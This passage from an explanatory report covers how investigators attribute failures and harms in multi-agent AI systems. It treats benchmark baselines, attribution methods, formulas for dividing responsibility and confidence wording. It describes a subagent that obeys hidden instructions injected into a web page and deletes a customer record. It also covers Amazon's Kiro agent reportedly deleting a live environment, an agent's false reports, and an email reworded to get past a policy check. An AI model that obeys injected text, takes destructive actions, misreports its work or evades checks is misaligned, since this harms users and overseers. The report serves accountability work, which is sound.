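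A more basic objection is that a failure may not have a single cause. If two errors are each enough to ruin a task, correcting only one doesn't prevent the failure. *DCFA* (2026) addresses this by defining the decisive error more broadly, as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. Suppose that correcting step 3 would raise the chance of success from 0 to 40%, correcting step 7 would raise it to 25%, and correcting both would raise it to 90%. *DCFA* would name step 3. Step 3 is a sensible first repair, but a report that named only that step would hide that the task would probably still fail after the repair. A single label also doesn't show how much responsibility each agent bears.

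### When the last step is usually right

A failed run may also have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that handle airline and retail customers' requests by changing a database. After each of the agent's changes, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. A step made this impossible in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In the rest, the agent could still have finished the job, but it stopped too early or handed the customer to a human.

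A benchmark needs a label for those runs too, so by convention it marks the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always close to the end. Always choosing the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of these runs. It beat every method Naagarajan and Streif tried on them, including a GPT-4o judge.

They recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best such rule (always first, always middle or always last) from a method's own:

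$$L = \text{Acc}(\text{method}) - \text{Acc}(\text{best positional rule})$$

On one set of airline runs, their method found 53% of the labelled steps, a higher score than any on TraceElephant. Always naming the last step scored 88% on those runs, so $L$ was −35 points.

This criticism applies to some benchmarks more than others. On the part of Who&When whose agent teams were generated automatically, the best positional rule is right only 16% of the time, and the best published method reaches 52%, for an $L$ of about 36 points. Several other published systems also beat the positional rule, but one, run with its official code, scored 15.1%, just below it. Among the failures with a confirmed decisive step, the positional rules did little better than chance.

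The share of failures with a confirmed step ranges from 0% for one model on airline tasks to 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks. Anyone quoting an accuracy figure should report this share and the score of the best positional rule. An investigator should be willing to conclude that the agent gave up and that no single step made the failure inevitable.

### Tracing a successful action to its sources

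An auditor may need to explain an action even when nothing failed. Suppose an airline's agent correctly cancels a reservation. The auditor might ask which policy allowed the cancellation, or where the agent got the reservation number. The answer to the first question is in the airline's rules and the customer's confirmation, and the answer to the second is in the customer's request. A method that identifies only the single most important message can't answer both.

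Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, make the question part of the input. The output is the source, where the basis for that aspect of the action first appeared, and the later messages that carried it to the action. Their method doesn't need access to the model that acted:

1. Software writes an alternative to the action that leaves out whatever the question is about. For the reservation number, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that number.
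2. A small open model reads the history and chooses between the real action and the alternative. The software calculates how sensitive its preference is to each token in the history.
3. Tokens related to the question get a higher score.
4. The software combines the token scores for each message and ranks the messages.
5. Two other small models repeat the process. If all three rank the same message first, it is the source. Otherwise another model chooses from their top three.
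6. Up to four messages between the source and the action, chosen by their combined ranks, complete the chain.

If $a_i$ is the sensitivity to token $i$, $R_i$ is its similarity to the question, and $\lambda$ controls how much the question matters, a message with $n$ scored tokens gets

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i e^{R_i/\lambda}$$

The square root keeps long messages from ranking highest just because they are long. If each token scores 0.5 in a 4-token message and 0.08 in a 100-token message, a plain sum ranks the long message higher, by 8 to 2. With the square root, the short message ranks higher, by 1.0 to 0.8.

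On 1,041 test questions, the method found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models tested. It took about 7 seconds per question, while Claude took 14. When Liu and colleagues kept the action and its history the same but asked about something else, the original source fell well down the ranking.

Recovering the rest of the chain was harder. Both the method and Claude got the complete set of intermediate messages right only about 30% of the time. Each test question also had exactly one labelled source, whereas a real action may depend on several. GPT-5.6 drafted the labels, and people checked them. Two reviewers checked some of the same cases and agreed on 97.2% of them.

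The sensitivity scores come from small models that played no part in the original action. The scores can show which message would have mattered to those models, but the agent may have relied on something else. Liu and colleagues say that a recovered chain doesn't prove what caused the decision inside the acting model or assign responsibility to individuals. The chain is most useful as a list of messages to read first.

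### From failed tasks to harmful actions

The definitions carry over fairly well if "the harm happened" replaces "the task failed". They may even fit harmful actions better than ordinary failures, since deleting a record can make a goal unreachable, whereas giving up usually doesn't. In one set of runs by Naagarajan and Streif, 15 of 47 failures involved harmful changes to the database. The last-step rule was right 15% of the time in that set, and a judge was right 32% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so this is only weak evidence that judges are more useful for such cases.

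The accuracy figures are less likely to carry over to investigations of harmful actions, where the investigator usually knows which call did the damage and wants to know which instruction, document or missed check led to it. The earliest thing to correct might be a hostile web page, which isn't any agent's step. A run can also complete its task and still do harm. If an agent books the right flight but also sends the passenger's passport to a stranger, there is no task failure for a judge to trace.

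Liu and colleagues' method suits these questions better, and they tested it on ATBench, a benchmark for diagnosing unsafe behaviour. It identified the source of the risk in 39.4% of cases, compared with 33.6% for the best general-purpose model. Even a model trained for that benchmark reached only about 47%.

Judges also rely on what the agents wrote, which may be false, as it was in the Replit case. Before anyone acts on a judge's answer, an investigator should check the named step against the records of the service where the action took effect.

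## Dividing responsibility and stating the finding

After an investigator identifies the step that did the damage, several parties may still be responsible. A standard example in computer security comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes how a compiler (a program that translates code) destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Users of the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there, and the billing file was in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the output file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing data.

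Hardy asks who is to blame and finds that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the operators gave the compiler permission to write in that directory. From then on, the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its operators, and no way to indicate which authority it was using. A program in this position is called a confused deputy. Someone without authority can get it to use its own authority for them.

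Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use it only for that output. A log of capabilities would also help an investigator see which authority the compiler used for each write.

### Three correct answers after a prompt injection

An agent that obeys injected text is also a confused deputy. Suppose user-417 asks orchestrator A to compare suppliers, and A assigns the reading to subagent B. One supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction for agents to delete customer record 88. B has permission to delete records, so it deletes record 88.

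| Question | Answer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who executed the call? | B | The service's log and the token |
| Whose authority did the call use? | User-417's, passed on by A | The delegation records |
| Where did the instruction come from? | Whoever wrote the hidden text | B's saved input |

All three answers are correct. B's operator needs the first to stop the right instance, and whoever manages permissions needs the second. The police would mainly want the third. Reporting only that "B was responsible" will mislead at least some readers.

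*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for agents too. Capabilities could have stopped B from deleting the record. But Hardy's compiler received the file name separately from everything else, while a model receives the user's request and the supplier's page in one context. If B misuses a capability it legitimately holds, the capability doesn't show whose instruction B was following.

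*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, relates these attacks to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted inputs can influence things that ought to be trusted. The closest practical test for B would be to replay the task with and without the hidden text.

### Two ways to divide responsibility

A company that has to split a repair bill may want numerical shares of responsibility. In a simpler case without the hidden text, A wrongly tells both B and C to delete a record. The harm occurs if A errs and at least one subagent carries out the instruction. In this case, both subagents carry it out.

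The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, adds the parties one at a time in every possible order. It credits the party whose arrival makes the harm happen:

| Order | Party that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. B and C get 1/6 each.

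Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility instead. Count the smallest number of other things, $k$, that would have to change before the outcome depended on this party alone. The party's degree is then

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

If A hadn't erred, there would have been no harm, so $k$ is 0 and A's degree is 1. B's choice matters only if C doesn't act, which is one change, so $k$ is 1 and B's degree is 1/2. C's degree is 1/2 for the same reason.

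The results differ because the Shapley value divides a fixed total, while Chockler and Halpern measure how close each party came to being decisive. Their degrees of responsibility add up to 2 here, so they don't work as shares of a bill. With nine subagents instead of two, the Shapley value would give A 9/10 and each subagent 1/90, while the degrees would be 1 and 1/9.

The methods also need different information. To calculate the Shapley value, an investigator has to know what would have happened under every combination of parties. There are eight combinations for three parties and 1,024 for ten, and each has to be run several times if the agents behave randomly. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines Shapley values with causal inference to diagnose failures of language-model agents.

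Chockler and Halpern's method requires a model of how each action led to the next, and its results depend on the details of that model. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. A model that ignores the order gives each of them a degree of responsibility of 1/2. A better model, which includes the order, gives Billy 0 and Suzy either 1 or 1/2, depending on which hypothetical situations it allows. Likewise, if B had already deleted the record when C's call arrived, C's degree would fall from 1/2 to 0. The Shapley calculation above ignores the order and would still give C 1/6.

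Some evidence suggests that these degrees of responsibility match ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which the degrees predicted how people assign responsibility within a group better than a simple counterfactual test did. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) also compares the underlying definition of causation with a legal test called NESS. An act passes this test if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. A, B and C would all pass, but the test gives only a yes or a no.

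### What the parties knew and intended

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what a party knew before acting. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who has it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose B had reason to think A's instruction had a 10% chance of being wrong, and expected C to act as well. B's blame is its expected responsibility, $0.1 \times 1/2 = 0.05$. If B ought to have checked a policy that would have revealed the error, its blame by that standard is 1/2. It is hard to say what a language model "knew", so asking what its input contained and what its operator should have known is usually more useful.

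Neither formula includes intention. In the injection case, the deletion required the hidden text, B's obedience and B's broad permissions, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3 and a degree of 1. The attacker therefore scores the same as an administrator who was careless with permissions, which few people would accept as a moral or legal verdict. *MACIE* (2025), which also uses Shapley values, describes causal attribution as necessary but not sufficient for moral or legal responsibility.

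Hu and colleagues hold parties responsible only for harm they could have foreseen. They assign the remaining responsibility to institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation. This makes the shares add up to 1, but responsibility that nobody wants could too easily be counted as part of the remainder.

### Blame when agents respond to one another

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared several formulas for agents that cooperate over a series of decisions. Four of them give these results for A, B and C:

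| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average participation | 1/3 | 4/21 | 4/21 | 5/7 |

The Banzhaf index weights every combination of the other parties equally, and here the blame it assigns adds up to more than the total harm. Marginal contribution measures only the harm each party could have prevented alone, so it assigns no blame to B or C. If preventing the harm required two parties to change, it would assign no blame to anyone.

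A less obvious flaw of the Shapley value is that it can assign an agent more blame after the agent changes its behaviour in a way that improves the overall result. Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this while also assigning all the blame, treating equal contributors equally and clearing those who contributed nothing. Their own method, average participation, relaxes some of these requirements and leaves part of the blame unassigned.

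They also propose that an agent shouldn't get more blame just because the investigator doesn't know how the agents behave. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To satisfy it, the investigator gives each agent the lowest blame that fits the evidence.

The same idea works when the log is incomplete. Suppose it doesn't show whether C acted. If C did, the Shapley values for A, B and C are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If C didn't, they are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Taking the lowest value for each agent gives A 1/2, B 1/6 and C 0, and leaves 1/3 unassigned. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' simulations, a simple best estimate typically assigned an agent too much blame, and more so as uncertainty grew. The cautious method never assigned an agent too much, but it assigned less blame overall.

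Responsibility is also hard to divide because agents react to each other. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses a puzzle in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. A standard definition counts the antidote as a cause of the person's survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. If a subagent attempts risky changes only when a verifier is running, an investigator could make the same mistake by imagining the same change without the verifier, a situation that would never have occurred. In the paper's simulated card games, correcting for such problems changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the method.

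*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) traces how one decision affects the outcome through later ones. In a simulated sepsis case, a clinician followed an AI's advice and the treatment failed. Overriding the advice at step 10 would have given an estimated 82% chance of success. About 46% of that effect came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest came from changes in the patient's condition. A similar analysis could show how much of the damage from an orchestrator's bad instruction depended on its subagents' later choices.

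*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) also takes into account what each party was capable of. In its example, two cars approach an icy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have failed 20% of the time for the first car and 60% for the second. The first car's responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first was better able to stop. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither, since that was the chance of a crash even if both had braked.

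All these methods require a model of what would have happened otherwise. For a real agent system, that model is usually rough, so a share of "about two thirds" is easier to defend than 0.67.

### The dispute over Kiro

Parties to a real incident tend to treat one necessary cause as *the* cause rather than calculate shares of responsibility. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers a Financial Times report about a 13-hour interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

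Amazon replied on 20 February 2026, according to TechTarget. The company blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected one service in one region. Customers use that service to analyse their costs. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

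These accounts mostly answer different questions, so both could be largely true:

| Claim | What it explains | Record that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro decided to delete the environment | Who chose the action | Kiro's transcript, including any request for approval |
| The role was misconfigured | Why the system allowed it | The role's permissions before the event |
| Nobody else had to approve the change | Why nobody stopped it | The approval rules then in force |
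| Any tool could have caused it | Whether AI made it more likely | How often engineers with similar access do this by hand |

If the Financial Times is right that Kiro decided to delete the environment, the outage required both that decision and the excess permissions. In its statement, Amazon explains why a deletion was possible but neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose it. The transcript is the most important evidence here because it could show who made the final choice. That was the engineer if they saw a request to delete the environment and approved it, or Kiro if the engineer had turned such requests off.

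Both sides' evidence has limits. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the access explanation, while the Financial Times relied on anonymous sources. After the event, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder thinks this fits poorly with the claim of simple user error, but peer review guards against mistakes by engineers and agents alike, so the new requirement is weak evidence for either account.

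Retelling can also overstate a finding. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, says Kiro made "unauthorized changes". But the Financial Times reported that the engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes.

A similar argument followed outages of Amazon's shopping site in March. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links a crash to "inaccurate advice" that an agent had taken from an old wiki. If an engineer acted on that advice, the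 engineer was the executor, and the agent passed on an error that came from the wiki.

### Grading each link

An investigator can avoid much of this confusion by treating a finding as a series of separate claims. Nian and colleagues propose that a verdict state the action, its context, whether it broke a given policy, who was responsible and how well the evidence is protected. They allow "undecidable" as an answer to the policy question. For example, if deletions need prior approval but the log has no field for approvals, an investigator can't tell from the log whether B broke the rule, however many entries it has.

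Context can also change the verdict. An email that an agent sends after human approval looks fine, but it may be the second attempt, reworded after a policy check blocked the first.

For the deletion of record 88, an investigator could proceed as follows:

1. List the rival explanations. B may have obeyed the hidden text, followed an instruction from A or made its own mistake. Another copy of B may have made the call. So may someone who isn't on the list of candidates at all, such as a thief with a copy of the token.
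2. Grade each link separately, assuming that the earlier links hold.
3. State which link is weakest and why.
4. Name the evidence that would overturn the finding, and who might have it.

Investigators can easily forget that the responsible actor may not be on their list of candidates. If the evidence favours three candidates in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, the first has a 60% chance of being responsible only if the list is complete. If there is a 20% chance that it was somebody else, the first candidate's chance drops to 48%.

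Here are some invented grades for the case:

| Link | Grade | Chain so far, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| The service deleted record 88 after this call | 99% | 99% |
| Instance b-07 of agent B issued the call | 95% | 94% |
| It was working under A's delegation del-2 | 90% | 85% |
| The hidden text led it to choose the deletion | 65% | 55% |

The last column multiplies the grades:

$$0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.65 \approx 0.55$$

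So with three strong links and one weak one, the whole account is only slightly more likely than not to be true. The investigator can still report the executor with 94% confidence, because that finding doesn't depend on the weaker links below it.

If the links aren't independent, the answer can change in either direction. The whole chain can't be more likely than its weakest link, so 65% is the maximum. The chances of failure are 1%, 5%, 10% and 35%. They add up to 51%, so the chain is at least 49% likely even if no two links ever fail together. Suppose the second and third links both rely on the gateway's log, and the third always fails when the second does. Together they are then 90% likely instead of 85.5%, and the chain rises to 58%. (Grading each link on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, as in step 2, takes care of this, since multiplying those grades is exact.)

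Dependence *within* a link is more dangerous. Suppose the investigator started with odds of 1 to 4 that b-07 was working under del-2, then found two logs that, taken alone, would each multiply those odds by six. If the logs are independent, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second log is a copy of the first, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and the probability of the whole chain falls from 55% to 37%. The investigator can avoid this error by finding out where each log got its data before counting it as confirmation.

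### Model wordings

A finding about an executor should say where the evidence stops:

> The service deleted customer record 88 at 10:15 UTC on 4 December 2026, after a call that presented token t-55. The token server had issued t-55 to agent instance b-07. We think it very likely (about 94%) that b-07 made the call. The main doubt is whether anyone else had a copy of the token. Evidence of t-55 in use on another machine would make us reconsider. We make no finding about why b-07 made the call.

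A finding about a delegation has to separate the grant from the request:

> We think it very likely (about 85%) that b-07 issued the call under delegation del-2, which orchestrator A granted while working for user-417. We found no evidence that either A or user-417 asked for the deletion. The link to del-2 is the weakest part of this finding because it depends on the gateway's log. Evidence that b-07 had a second active delegation at 10:15 could overturn it.

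The last wording is for a set of candidates, in a version of the case where the caller used a shared account:

> Three explanations fit the records: b-07 issued the call, b-08 issued it, or an employee issued it through the shared account. We have no sound basis for ranking them. All three would make Example Ltd the operator. The container platform's start-up log could distinguish b-07 from b-08, and we asked for it on 5 December. We also can't rule out that an outsider issued the call using a copy of the account's key.

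### Confidence scales and the cost of a wrong name

Words like "likely" mean different things to different readers, so intelligence agencies attach numbers to them. The US standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the UK uses a "probability yardstick" from its Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

| Finding | Probability | US term | UK term |
|---|---|---|---|
| b-07 issued the call | 94% | Very likely (80–95%) | None, since it falls between "highly likely" (80–90%) and "almost certain" (95% and above) |
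| It acted under del-2 | 85% | Very likely | Highly likely |
| The whole chain, including the hidden text | 55% | On the border of "roughly even chance" (45–55%) and "likely" (55–80%) | Likely or probable (55–75%) |

Cyber attributions often use levels of confidence instead. A 2018 guide from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes high confidence as beyond reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing and the alternatives have only circumstantial support. Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way but there are significant gaps. These descriptions cover the alternatives and the gaps, which a bare percentage doesn't. But when "high confidence" isn't defined, as in Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns, readers have to guess what it means. The best option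 is to give the percentage, the confidence level and the main gap in the evidence.

Whether to name anyone also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $C_w$ be the cost of naming the wrong system and $C_n$ the cost of naming none when the suspect was the right one. If the suspect is right with probability $p$, naming it has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_n}$$

Blackstone's ratio of ten to one for these harms gives a threshold of about 91%. The investigator could then name b-07 as the executor, but could not publicly blame the supplier's page, because the chain leading to it has a probability of only 55%. Mistakenly pausing b-07 for an hour would do much less harm than a false accusation. If a mistaken pause does a fifth as much harm as leaving a harmful agent running, the threshold for pausing is only 17%, so evidence too weak to justify an accusation can still justify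 a pause.

Naming the wrong culprit harms the accused operator and tends to end the search while the real culprit keeps running. Naming no one also has drawbacks. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that agents that receive no penalty for bad behaviour may go on behaving badly. An investigator who can't yet name anyone should at least ask the vendors to preserve their logs.
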